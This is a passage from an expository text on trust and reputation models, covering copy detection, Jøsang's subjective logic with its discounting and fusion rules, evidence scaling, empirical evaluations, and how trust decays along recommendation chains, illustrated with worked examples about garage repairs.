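| The two sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
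| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about twenty shared right answers. Map-makers and directory compilers have long relied on this principle when they plant false entries to catch plagiarists.

To tell who copied whom, the method compares each site's accuracy on the answers they share with its accuracy on the rest. A site that is much better or worse on its own material than on the shared answers is more likely to be the copier. The method then reduces the likely copier's vote. If there is a 90% chance that a site copies, and copiers copy 80% of their answers, its agreement with the original counts for 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of a vote.

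The program finds copiers by the wrong answers they share, but it must discount the copiers to identify which answers are wrong. It therefore alternates between the two steps, which usually works if enough independent sites cover the same questions. If copies greatly outnumber originals, a false answer may look true from the start, and the program will then miss the copying because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers.

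Two sites can also share a mistake without copying each other, for example by relying on the same faulty reference book. Reducing their combined weight is still right, since their agreement adds little evidence. Scale is a harder problem, because comparing every pair among 119 million pages would take about seven quadrillion comparisons. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues left copy detection at that scale to future work, so their trust scores could count a copied fact as independent support.

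## How does subjective logic express and pass on uncertain trust?

A Beta curve shows how good a source's record is and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recommendation involves two such curves, because Alice is unsure of Bob, and Bob is unsure of the mechanic he recommends. Subjective logic is a set of rules for combining such uncertain judgements. Jøsang, who also helped design the Beta reputation system, published an early version of it in 1997. Song and Barber describe it as one of the first approaches to model uncertainty in trust explicitly.

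### Trust as a single number

An earlier method came close. Beth, Borcherding and Klein (1994), in *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks*, already separated functional from referral trust, which they called direct trust and recommendation trust. If Bob has had p good experiences with a source and no bad ones, his functional trust in it is

V = 1 − αᵖ

Here α is a high level of reliability, such as 0.99, and V is roughly the probability that the source's reliability exceeds α. With α = 0.99, a hundred good experiences give V = 0.63. The exact exponent would be p + 1, but the researchers used p so that an unknown source would score zero.

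When Bob passes his experiences on, Alice scales them down by her referral trust in him. If that trust is 0.5, his 100 experiences count as 50, and V falls to 0.39.

When several chains lead to the same source, a weak chain can lower the combined value if it ends with the same witness as a stronger one. In an example from Beth and colleagues, three chains yield values of 0.738, 0.206 and 0.204. The first two end with the same witness, so the method averages their evidence and then adds the evidence from the third. The result is 0.637, lower than the first chain would have given alone. The researchers acknowledge that the combined value may rise or fall as new chains appear, and advise calculating it only when all the chains are known.

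The main shortcoming of Beth and colleagues' method is that a single number represents both the quality and the length of a record. For referral trust, the exponent is the number of good recommendations minus the number of bad ones, and the value is zero if there are at least as many bad ones as good. An adviser with 50 good recommendations and 50 bad ones scores zero, as does an adviser nobody has ever consulted. A single bad experience ends functional trust, so it can't reflect a mixed record. Beth and colleagues saw no need for degrees of distrust, since they thought nobody should entrust anything to a distrusted party.

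### Opinions

In subjective logic, an opinion is a judgement about a statement that must be either true or false, such as "Dave's next repair will go well". It has three parts that sum to one: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). Uncertainty is the share left over for lack of evidence. A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability assumed before there is any evidence. Together they give an expected value, which is the probability to use when a decision requires one:

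E = b + ua

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, derives opinions from evidence. Someone who has seen p outcomes in favour of the statement and n against it has the opinion

(b, d, u) = (p, n, 2)/(p + n + 2)

Seven good repairs and one bad one give the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With a base rate of 0.5, its expected value is 0.8, the same score the Beta reputation system gives a seller with that record. The formula also works in reverse, with p = 2b/u and n = 2d/u, so an opinion and a Beta curve contain the same information.

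Škorić and colleagues derive the formula from four requirements, which determine everything except the constant 2. Belief and disbelief must be in the same ratio as p and n, and belief, disbelief and uncertainty must sum to one. Uncertainty must be complete when there is no evidence and must approach zero as evidence accumulates. The value 2 matches the flat starting curve. With a larger constant, people would need more evidence to become equally confident.

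The base rate matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose nine out of ten garages in Alice's town do good work, so she starts with a base rate of 0.9. After one bad repair, her opinion of a garage is (0, 0.33, 0.67), with an expected value of 0.6. A base rate of 0.5 would give 0.33. After 50 good repairs and 50 bad ones, the two base rates give almost the same expected value, 0.51 and 0.50.

### Ignorance and even odds

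Jøsang's *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains* uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg to show why uncertainty needs its own number. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and another holds exactly 50 of each. Someone forced to give a probability of drawing red would say 0.5 for both. Written as opinions (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), however, the first is (0, 0, 1) and the second is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A few draws from the first urn should change the estimate, but draws from the second should not, because its proportion is already known. The second opinion corresponds to an infinite amount of evidence, which nobody has about a real source. Even 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones leave some uncertainty, giving (0.49, 0.49, 0.02).

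Ellsberg found that people care about the difference. In another of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. In Jøsang's account, red and black have the same expected value, 1/3, but the opinion about red has no uncertainty, while the opinion about black has an uncertainty of 2/3. If people choose the more certain of two equally good bets, both preferences make sense.

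This explanation depends on a tie-breaking rule that Jøsang added to the mathematics. Because he ranks opinions by expected value first, the rule also implies that people would switch to black as soon as its expected value was slightly higher, but someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds might not switch.

Separating belief from uncertainty is useful even without a theory of betting. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) describes a military analyst who uses reports of troop movements to judge which of three plans a country is following. The most probable plan is "no aggression", at 0.54, but belief in that plan is zero. The whole figure comes from multiplying a base rate of 0.7 by an uncertainty of 0.77. A commander who saw only the 0.54 would not know that the little evidence available supports minor operations (0.16) or an invasion (0.07).

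### Discounting a report

Suppose Dave has just opened a garage and Alice asks Bob about it. Bob has given Alice good advice eight times and never bad advice, so her opinion of him as an adviser is (0.8, 0, 0.2). Bob has seen six of Dave's repairs go well and two go badly, so his opinion that the next one will go well is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Call Alice's opinion of Bob (b₁, d₁, u₁) and Bob's opinion of the claim (b₂, d₂, u₂). The discounting rule gives Alice this opinion of the claim:

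b = b₁b₂

d = b₁d₂

u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

Alice's belief is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, her disbelief is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and her uncertainty is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. She keeps Bob's base rate for the claim. If that rate is 0.5, the expected value falls from 0.70 for Bob to 0.66 for Alice.

Converting the discounted opinion back into evidence turns Bob's six good repairs and two bad ones into about 2.7 and 0.9 for Alice. Both counts are multiplied by 16/36, as they would be if the Beta reputation system were applied to the same records. That system's complicated multiplier is this discounting rule written in terms of evidence.

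The rule moves Alice's distrust of Bob (d₁) into her uncertainty about the claim. If her opinion of him were (0, 0.8, 0.2), she would end up with (0, 0, 1), whatever he said about Dave. Jøsang interprets distrust of an adviser as the view that the adviser doesn't know whether the claim is true, and so gives Alice no reason to believe or reject it. This is also a sensible precaution, because if distrust of an adviser became disbelief in the claim, anyone could discredit a true claim by getting a known liar to repeat it.

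For longer chains, Alice applies the rule repeatedly, starting from either end. If there were another adviser between her and Bob, as trusted as Bob, her opinion would be (0.38, 0.13, 0.49). The ratio of belief to disbelief remains three to one, but the expected value moves towards the base rate.

The rule uses the opinion Bob states, which may differ from the one he holds. It also assumes that people in the chain behave the same way towards everyone. Jøsang warns that they may not, for example because of hostility between particular members. The mechanic who gave Bob's car special attention out of affection also broke this assumption.

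### Fusing independent reports

Alice now asks Carol, whom she trusts as much as Bob. Carol has seen eight other repairs at Dave's garage, and again six went well and two went badly. After discounting, Carol's report gives Alice a second opinion of (0.48, 0.16, 0.36).

To combine two independent opinions, subjective logic uses cumulative fusion, which Jøsang's earlier papers call consensus. With subscripts B and C for the opinions Alice gets through Bob and Carol, the rule is:

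b = (b_B × u_C + b_C × u_B)/k

d = (d_B × u_C + d_C × u_B)/k

u = (u_B × u_C)/k

where k = u_B + u_C − u_B × u_C

Each opinion is weighted by the other's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion has more influence. In the example, k = 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.36² = 0.5904. Belief is therefore 2 × 0.48 × 0.36/0.5904, or about 0.585.

| Opinion of Dave's next repair | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Equivalent evidence (good, bad) |
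|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's own | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 6.0, 2.0 |
| Alice's, after hearing Bob | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.660 | 2.7, 0.9 |
| Alice's, after hearing Bob and Carol | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.695 | 5.3, 1.8 |

As the last column shows, fusion adds up the good and bad evidence behind the two opinions separately, then converts the totals back into an opinion. Alice is still slightly less certain than Bob, because 16 second-hand observations from people she doesn't fully trust count for about as much as seven of her own.

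An opinion of (0, 0, 1) adds nothing, so a witness whom Alice completely distrusts has no effect on the result. Jøsang illustrates this with a judge who hears three witnesses. All three support a statement with an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1). The judge trusts the first at (0.9, 0, 0.1), distrusts the second at (0, 0.9, 0.1) and knows almost nothing about the third, at (0.1, 0, 0.9). The first witness alone would bring the judge's belief to 0.810. The second changes nothing, and the third raises the belief only to about 0.813.

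Fusion treats disagreement as evidence on both sides. Combining (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), so two well-informed people who contradict each other leave the listener less uncertain than either of them. This happens because uncertainty in subjective logic depends only on the amount of evidence, whereas Wang and Singh's measure of certainty falls when outcomes conflict. The lower uncertainty is reasonable if Dave's work really is good half the time, but less so if the two reports differ so much that one of them is probably false.

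### When the reports overlap

Cumulative fusion double-counts evidence if the reports it combines share an origin. In *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, Jøsang, Marsh and Pope give the example of friends who all predict sunshine because they heard the same weather forecast.

For people who have observed the same events, they propose averaging the evidence instead of adding it. In the formulas for belief and disbelief, k then becomes u_B + u_C, and uncertainty becomes 2 × u_B × u_C/(u_B + u_C). If Bob and Carol had watched the same eight repairs, Alice's opinion would stay at (0.48, 0.16, 0.36), as if she had never asked Carol. Averaging is useful when two people have recorded the same events differently, perhaps because one of them missed something. It may be a little too strict in Alice's case, because Carol's matching account makes it less likely that Bob misremembered or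 lied, yet averaging leaves Alice's opinion unchanged.

Reports can also overlap in part. If Bob also saw half of the repairs Carol saw, Jøsang and colleagues would split each report into a shared half and a separate half. They would average the shared halves, giving three good repairs and one bad one, and then add the separate halves. The total is nine good repairs and three bad ones, which is correct, since Bob and Carol saw 12 different repairs between them. But this method requires knowing how large the overlap is, and the researchers admit that dependence is difficult to identify.

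### Other ways to discount

Jøsang's interpretation of distrust is not the only possible one. Alice may think that Bob knows the truth and consistently says the opposite. Jøsang offers a rule for this, called opposite belief favouring, in which distrust turns the report around:

b = b₁b₂ + d₁d₂

d = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

u = u₁ + (b₁ + d₁)u₂

This is the "enemy of my enemy" reasoning that caused trouble in the Epinions experiment. Jøsang advises using it only where the situation makes it plausible, and doubts that it makes sense over more than two links.

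A third rule covers advice from strangers. Suppose a traveller arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person he meets to recommend a mechanic. He has no evidence about this person, so his opinion is (0, 0, 1), and the standard rule gives the advice no weight, although most people would take it. The base-rate-sensitive rule therefore replaces b₁ with the expected value of the traveller's trust, b₁ + a₁u₁, and multiplies both the belief and the disbelief in the report by that value.

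The table applies all three rules to Bob's report of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with a base rate of 0.5 for advisers.

| Alice's opinion of Bob | Standard rule | Opposite belief | Base-rate-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts him (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.48, 0.16, 0.36) | (0.48, 0.16, 0.36) | (0.54, 0.18, 0.28) |
| Distrusts him (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.16, 0.48, 0.36) | (0.06, 0.02, 0.92) |
| Knows nothing about him (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) |

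The base-rate-sensitive rule can make Alice far too sure. If the base rate for honesty in the town is 0.99 and the stranger is completely certain, the traveller ends up with (0.99, 0, 0.01). Justifying that opinion from experience would take 198 good outcomes and no bad ones, but he has spoken to only one stranger. Since the effect could grow along a chain, Jøsang suggests using this rule only for the last link that passes trust on. He calls the standard rule "safe and conservative", which seems fair where strangers may be attackers. Under the standard rule, however, newcomers have no influence until somebody has evidence about them.

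### Applying the rules to signed keys

Subjective logic can judge whether a key is valid using degrees of belief instead of PGP's counts of trusted signatures. Jøsang expresses the validity of the signer's key and the signer's owner trust as opinions, and combines them with a version of logical "and". This operation multiplies the two beliefs as if they were probabilities, and disbelief in either condition increases disbelief in the combination. Alice then uses the combined opinion to discount the signer's opinion of the new key.

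In one of his examples, A's opinion of B as an introducer is (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), and A's opinion that B's key is authentic is (0.98, 0, 0.02). A's belief that both are true is 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.941. B's belief that E's key is authentic is 0.98, so A's belief is 0.941 × 0.98 = 0.922, and A's full opinion of that key is (0.922, 0, 0.078). A second signature can make up for a weaker first one. Both B and C have signed F's key, and A's fused opinion of it is (0.951, 0.004, 0.045).

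PGP would reduce such a result to a fixed label, "valid" or "marginal". Jøsang's method keeps the opinion, so a user can accept a key for casual messages but reject it for a large payment.

His rule that recommenders report only first-hand experience also addresses Christianson's objection to transitive trust. Alice has to collect every recommendation along a chain herself, so she can see who made each one. If she has her own opinion of an intermediary, she can use it instead of the one she received, or ignore that chain. This gives her the veto Christianson wanted, but it helps only when she knows something about the intermediaries.

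### Reducing a network

In a real network, chains split and rejoin. Trust network analysis handles this much as an engineer simplifies an electrical circuit:

1. Where links follow one another in a single line, replace them with one link by discounting.
2. Where several links run side by side between the same two points, replace them with one link by fusion.
3. Repeat until a single link connects Alice to the claim.

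The order of operations matters. Suppose neither Bob nor Carol has been to Dave's garage, but both recommend Erin, who has seen six good repairs and two bad ones there. Alice trusts Bob and Carol at (0.8, 0, 0.2) each, and each of them trusts Erin at the same level.

Alice should first work out how far to trust Erin. Each chain gives her the opinion (0.64, 0, 0.36) of Erin, and fusing the two opinions gives (0.78, 0, 0.22). She then discounts Erin's report once, which gives (0.468, 0.156, 0.376). If she instead followed each chain all the way to Dave and fused the results, she would get (0.508, 0.169, 0.323). The second result is more certain because it counts Erin's report twice.

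With two go-betweens, Erin's eight observations count as 3.3 in the correct calculation and 4.2 in the wrong one. With ten equally trusted go-betweens, they count as 6.2 and 21. As more people vouch for Erin, the wrong figure grows without limit, but the correct one never exceeds eight.

According to Škorić and colleagues, the formula for a network is in canonical form if every link appears in it only once. The wrong calculation fails this test because Erin's opinion of Dave appears twice.

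Some networks have no canonical form, meaning that no sequence of discounting and fusion uses every link exactly once. For example, if Carol recommends Bob as well as Erin, Alice's trust in Carol supports both the chain through Bob and the chain that goes straight to Erin. Loops, in which people recommend one another, cause the same problem. Alice can either count some evidence twice or, as is usual in subjective logic, delete links until the remaining network has a canonical form. Deleting Carol's recommendation of Bob would avoid the double counting, but Alice would lose what Carol knows about him.

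## Which problems does subjective logic have, and do the repairs work?

Trust network analysis can count evidence twice when one link belongs to several chains. The same error can occur with a single adviser. Suppose Alice asks only Bob about Dave's garage. Bob's spring notes record six repairs that went well and two that went badly, and his autumn notes record the same results for eight more. Each set of notes gives him the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and Alice's opinion of Bob as an adviser is still (0.8, 0, 0.2). She can fuse his two reports and discount the result, or discount each report and then fuse them.

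| Order | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent evidence (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse, then discount | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.289 | 3.7, 1.2 |
| Discount, then fuse | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 5.3, 1.8 |

If Alice discounts Bob's two reports before fusing them, she gets exactly the opinion she formed when Bob and Carol each reported on eight repairs. This treats Bob's reports as if they came from two people. But if Bob is unreliable, both of his reports are worthless, whereas Carol could still be reliable. Alice should therefore fuse Bob's reports first, then discount the result once for his reliability.

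Discounting does not distribute over fusion the way multiplication distributes over addition, where a(b + c) equals ab + ac. An adviser could therefore gain influence by splitting evidence into separate reports, and the gain grows as the reports get smaller. If Bob reported his 16 repairs one at a time and Alice discounted each report separately, they would count as 11.6 repairs instead of 4.9.

The order of fusing and discounting can also change the balance between belief and disbelief. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities. His opinion is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) after Monday's experiments and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) after Tuesday's, and Alice trusts him at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Fusing first gives her (0.227, 0.324, 0.449), while discounting first gives (0.314, 0.341, 0.345), which is much closer to an even split. Discounting shrinks a long record proportionally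 more than a short one, so Monday's results, which are more numerous and mostly negative, lose more of their weight than Tuesday's.

### Deleting links and splitting them

Fusing first is easy with one adviser, but in some networks no order uses every link just once. Jøsang and Bhuiyan compare two ways to deal with this in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*. In their example, Alice trusts Bob and Carol, both of them report on Dave, and Bob also vouches for Carol as an adviser. Three chains lead from Alice to Dave. Alice's trust in Bob and Carol's opinion of Dave each appear in two of them.

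The usual method deletes the least certain chain. If all five opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1), it deletes the long chain through Bob and then Carol, which removes Bob's opinion of Carol. The two short chains then give Alice an opinion of (0.895, 0, 0.105).

Deletion loses more information when Bob's opinion would surprise Alice. Suppose his opinion of Carol is (0, 0.9, 0.1), a strong warning. The long chain then has no belief, which makes it the least certain, so the method deletes it and the warning is lost. If Alice had fused the warning with her own opinion of Carol, her belief in Carol as an adviser would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.63.

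Edge splitting keeps every link but divides the evidence behind any link that appears twice. An opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) corresponds to 18 good experiences, so Alice could assign nine of hers with Bob to the chain in which he reports on Dave and nine to the chain in which he recommends Carol. She would divide Carol's evidence about Dave in the same way. Each piece of evidence then counts only once, and fusing the two halves of a link restores the original opinion.

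However, an even split leaves Alice with an uncertainty of 0.123, more than if she had deleted the link. Nine good experiences support a belief of only 0.82, so Alice trusts each half of Bob less than she would trust him undivided. Jøsang and Bhuiyan varied the proportions and found the lowest uncertainty, 0.105, when the short chains received all the evidence and the long one none, which is the same as deleting the long chain.

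They conclude that deletion is optimal, but they looked only for the lowest uncertainty and did not test whether the resulting opinions were accurate. A method that discards a warning can leave Alice very certain but wrong. They also tried only one set of opinions, all equal, and acknowledged that other values needed study. Edge splitting doesn't work on loops, so those still require deletion.

### The evidence ceiling

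Discounting also limits how much Alice can learn from Bob. If he has seen e repairs and her opinion of him is (0.8, 0, 0.2), his report gives her the equivalent of

8e/(e + 10)

repairs. Eight repairs count as 3.6, a hundred as 7.3 and a thousand as 7.9. The total never reaches 8, the limit that the Beta reputation system places on ratings from a member with Bob's record. In general, the ceiling is 2b/(1 − b), where b is Alice's belief in him.

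Škorić and colleagues put the ceiling at only a quarter of this, or two repairs in the example, because their derivation takes 1/u to be 1 + 2(p + n). Their own definition of an opinion makes it 1 + (p + n)/2, which gives a ceiling of eight. Their objection still applies, since a witness to a thousand repairs is treated almost the same as a witness to a million.

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, consider such a limit desirable. They describe a military analyst who gets a reading from a sensor with a history of random failures. They argue that even if the sensor reports a weapon with complete certainty, the analyst's belief in the weapon should not exceed their trust in the sensor. Škorić and colleagues reply that complete certainty represents an infinite amount of evidence, and any fraction of that is still infinite.

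The answer seems to depend on why Alice doubts Bob. If he has lost a fifth of his notes at random, a longer notebook makes up for the loss, and the ceiling discards good evidence. If there is a one-in-five chance that Dave paid him to invent the whole notebook, extra pages don't reduce that risk. Suppose the notebook is endless and three quarters of the repairs in it are good. With a base rate of 0.5, the standard rule gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is correct if the notebook is either wholly genuine or worthless. If Bob has only lost notes, the expected value should be 0.75.

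### Scaling evidence instead of opinions

Evidence-based subjective logic, the repair that Škorić and colleagues propose, treats every adviser as if some of his records were missing. It multiplies the good and bad outcomes Bob reports by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on Alice's opinion of him, and converts the result into an opinion. The simplest factor is her belief in him. Alternatives are the square root of that belief and the expected value of her trust, which gives some weight even to a stranger's reports.

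A factor of 0.8 reduces Bob's 12 good repairs and four bad ones to 9.6 and 3.2, which gives Alice the opinion (0.649, 0.216, 0.135). If she discounts his spring and autumn notes separately, each set becomes 4.8 good repairs and 1.6 bad ones, and adding the sets gives the same total. The order of discounting and adding therefore no longer matters, Bob gains nothing by reporting in instalments, and the ceiling is gone.

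This does not remove every form of double counting. In the earlier example, Bob and Carol both recommend Erin. If Alice scales Erin's report by 0.8 × 0.8 along each chain and adds the results, eight repairs become 10.2. To avoid this, she must still work out how far to trust Erin before scaling the report, which gives 6.9.

Škorić and colleagues prove that this restriction applies to every scaling rule that accepts a fully trusted adviser's evidence at face value. If Alice had two bodies of evidence that each made her trust Erin almost completely, she would count Erin's report once if she used them together but twice if she used them separately. Their procedure therefore forms a single combined opinion of each adviser before using that adviser's evidence.

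The procedure doesn't have to delete anything, even when people recommend one another in a loop. Evidence about a person can only shrink as it passes from person to person, so the total can't exceed what others have recorded about that person directly. This limit doesn't prove that the calculation always settles on one answer. For networks with loops, the researchers rely on experiments to show that it does.

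### Tests of evidence scaling

Škorić and colleagues first tried their rule on a small artificial network. The last adviser had seen 10 good outcomes and 90 bad ones. The adviser before it had five good and five bad records of the last adviser's reliability. The table shows how much evidence reached the first user, both in this case and when the last adviser's bad outcomes rose to 900.

| Method | Evidence received (good, bad), from 10 good and 90 bad | From 10 good and 900 bad |
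|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting, with a link deleted | 0.03, 0.28 | 0.004, 0.32 |
| Standard discounting, with double counting | 0.07, 0.58 | 0.007, 0.66 |
| Scaling by belief | 4.2, 37.5 | 4.2, 374.9 |
| Scaling by the square root of belief | 6.5, 58.1 | 6.5, 580.9 |

Only scaling passes along the tenfold increase in bad outcomes. The researchers defined scaling to do this, so the result confirms that their program works but doesn't show that scaling's conclusions are more accurate. They acknowledge that there is no correct answer to compare them with.

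A calculation from their own figures also shows that a moderately trusted source can produce near-certain belief if it reports enough good experiences. The first user had received good advice from the second 400 times and bad advice 300 times, which gives a belief of 0.57. The second user's record of the third was 10 good experiences and five bad. Scaling that record by 0.57 gives the first user a belief of 0.54 in the third. The third reports 500 good experiences with the fourth, which scale to 270, enough for a belief of 0.99 in the fourth. Standard discounting would give 0.33.

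A long record thus outweighs doubts about whoever reported it. Someone in the middle of a chain could exploit this by claiming an enormous record for an accomplice. Evidence scaling would count 10,000 invented dealings reported by a witness trusted at 0.8 as 8,000 dealings. TRAVOS guards against this kind of abuse. Škorić and colleagues left tests against slander, self-promotion and false identities to future work.

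They also applied the rule to records from Tribler, a file-sharing program. The data covered 44,796 interactions among 10,364 members, whom they grouped into 200 clusters. They counted uploads as good evidence and downloads as bad. Scaling by belief settled after 47 rounds of calculation, and scaling by its square root after 24. A version of standard subjective logic that kept the loops had not settled after 1,000 rounds, although by then its opinions were changing very little.

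Evidence scaling also delivered more evidence to more users, which the researchers count as an advantage, but they did not check whether the extra evidence helped predict who would share files. The test shows that the method is practical on a network full of loops, where deleting links would be a major task.

Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, had already proposed multiplying evidence by belief, and they did test predictions. In two networks, they hid one rating at a time, estimated it from the remaining chains and measured the error. One network was FilmTrust, where 538 film fans had given one another 1,234 trust ratings from 1 to 10. The other was a sample from a PGP network of 39,246 keys and 317,979 signatures, each with a trust level from 1 to 4.

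Evidence scaling and an older rule that discounts opinions predicted the share of good evidence about equally well. Scaling was better at predicting belief, which also depends on the amount of evidence. Hang and colleagues show the prediction errors only in charts, so scaling's advantage is hard to quantify.

The test of belief also relies on inferred evidence, because users gave only single ratings, which the researchers had to convert into good and bad experiences. One conversion treated every rating as ten experiences, so a FilmTrust rating of 4 became four good experiences and six bad ones. The other used a formula based on how people perceive differences in strength. Scaling did better with both conversions, but each conversion also determined the "true" certainty.

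Hang and colleagues also tested a selection rule as a remedy for double counting. When several chains lead to the same witness, the rule keeps only the chain with the highest belief. In their example, three chains with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 lead to a witness who has seen 50 good outcomes and five bad ones. Adding the chains counts these as 100 good and 10 bad, while selection counts them as 40 and 4.

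Yet selection made predictions worse on FilmTrust and left them about the same on the PGP network. Hang and colleagues suggest that FilmTrust ratings are impressions, so one user may rate another highly just because everyone else does. If so, the number of chains leading to someone is a clue to the hidden rating, and counting them all helps. This kind of test therefore calls for caution, because a method can predict what people think of someone without showing whether they are right.

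### Rival operators

Cerutti and colleagues tested their own rules for discounting and fusion in simulations where the truth was known. Each network had 50 agents, and each agent had a random probability of answering truthfully. The chance that one agent was linked to another ranged from 5% to 25%. Each agent put a question with a known answer to its contacts between 2 and 29 times and formed opinions of them from the results. An explorer then collected opinions about agents it had never met, and dishonest agents sometimes gave it random opinions.

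The published paper reports 1,250 explorations, while a preprint with the same title (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) reports 12,500. Only the larger number is compatible with the statistics in both versions.

Unlike Jøsang's rule, the new discounting rules all make Alice's opinion of a claim equal her opinion of Bob when Bob is completely certain of the claim. One does this by multiplication. Three others treat opinions as points in a triangle, with belief, disbelief and uncertainty at the corners, and move Bob's opinion into the part of the triangle where belief is no higher than Alice's belief in him. They differ in how much uncertainty they add. All four come with a fusion rule that averages opinions, giving more weight to trusted advisers.

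The table shows each rule's median error, with the error of Jøsang's rules on the same networks in brackets. One measure compares expected values, and the other is the distance between the whole opinion and the truth, which the researchers represented as an opinion with no uncertainty.

| Discounting rule | Error in expected value | Distance between opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, least added uncertainty | 0.141 (0.144) | 0.415 (0.585) |
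| Simple multiplication | 0.156 (0.155) | 0.454 (0.608) |
| Triangle, more uncertainty | 0.143 (0.142) | 0.457 (0.584) |
| Triangle, most uncertainty | 0.163 (0.145) | 0.607 (0.593) |

The best rule beat Jøsang's on both measures. Cerutti and colleagues describe its advantage as 5% and 56%, but these figures come from a comparison of ranks. The rule's median error was only 2% lower in expected value and 29% lower in distance. The distance measure also favours any rule that produces little uncertainty, because the truth has none. Decisions usually depend on the expected value, where the rules perform almost equally.

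If an adviser is certain that a claim is false, the winning rule makes Alice disbelieve it completely, however little she trusts the adviser. This is dangerous, and it does not show in the averages. The simple multiplication rule gives the same result, which Cerutti and colleagues call questionable. The requirement about claims made with certainty causes the opposite problem, because Alice will disbelieve a true claim if a known liar asserts it. Jøsang's rule avoids both problems by turning distrust into uncertainty. The simulated liars answered at random, so they did not exploit either weakness.

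Averaging prevents repeated reports from creating false certainty, but it also leaves Alice as uncertain after a hundred independent witnesses agree as she would be after hearing from one. The experiment changed discounting and fusion together, so its results can't show which change produced the gains.

### Unknown dependence

None of these rules can detect whether two reports describe the same events. If Bob and Carol each report six good repairs and two bad ones, Alice receives the same two opinions whether they saw 16 different repairs or the same eight. Any rule that uses only those opinions must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

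The gap can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose Alice has had five good repairs at Dave's garage, and then 20 people, each trusted at 0.8, tell her about a bad one. If each of them is describing a different repair, then with evidence scaling the reports count as 16 failures and lower the expected value of her next repair to 0.26. If they are all retelling one customer's story, the failure should count at most once, and the expected value is about 0.77.

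Škorić and colleagues define two observations as independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because one good repair at a garage makes another more likely. Alice needs observations that are independent once the garage's true quality is known. Separate repairs usually meet that condition, but 20 versions of one story don't, and neither do reports from witnesses who all misjudge repairs in the same way.

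Alice therefore needs information that opinions do not contain, such as which repairs each person saw or who told whom. Even the selection rule works only if she knows that several chains end with the same witness. If people followed Jøsang's requirement to report only first-hand experience, she would have much of this information. Copy detection can sometimes infer it from shared mistakes, but only with many answers from each source, and Alice has one story about one repair.

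Without that information, Alice can still calculate both extremes. For Bob and Carol, scaling gives (0.649, 0.216, 0.135) if they saw different repairs and (0.571, 0.190, 0.238) if they saw the same ones. The expected values are 0.72 and 0.69, so she would probably make the same choice either way. For the 20 people with a bad story, the extremes are 0.26 and 0.77, so she should find out where the story came from before she decides.

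## How fast should trust fade with distance and time?

A story can lose accuracy as people retell it, even if it has only one origin. Suppose each person in a chain hears a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Dave's garage opens on Sundays, and passes it on correctly with probability p. If r is the chance that one person has the right answer, the next person has it with probability

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

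The term (1 − p)(1 − r) covers the cases in which someone garbles a wrong answer back into the right one. Subtracting one half from this expression leaves (2p − 1)(r − ½), so the lead over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 at every link. If the original speaker knows the fact for certain, the chance that it is right after k links is

(1 + (2p − 1)ᵏ)/2

The table shows the result for p = 0.9, next to a rule that accepts everything within five links and nothing beyond.

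| Links | Chance that the fact is right | Share of the lead over a coin toss that remains | Weight under a depth limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 |

After five links, the chance of a correct answer is 0.66. The chance that nobody made a mistake is only 0.59, and the rest comes from mistakes that cancel out. Mistakes seldom cancel when a question has many possible wrong answers. With ten, the chance of a correct answer is 0.60.

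A report with a 0.66 chance of being right is weak evidence. If Alice thinks a claim has a probability of 0.1, hearing it through one link raises that to 0.50, but through five links only to 0.18.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently and equally often, and that they repeat a fact in their own words. Software that forwards a signed message makes no copying errors, so the message is as accurate after ten links as after one. Jøsang's rule that people pass recommendations on unaltered has the same effect. But each person can still misjudge whom to recommend, and a rule for reducing trust with distance has to allow for that error.

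### Limits, factors and shortest chains

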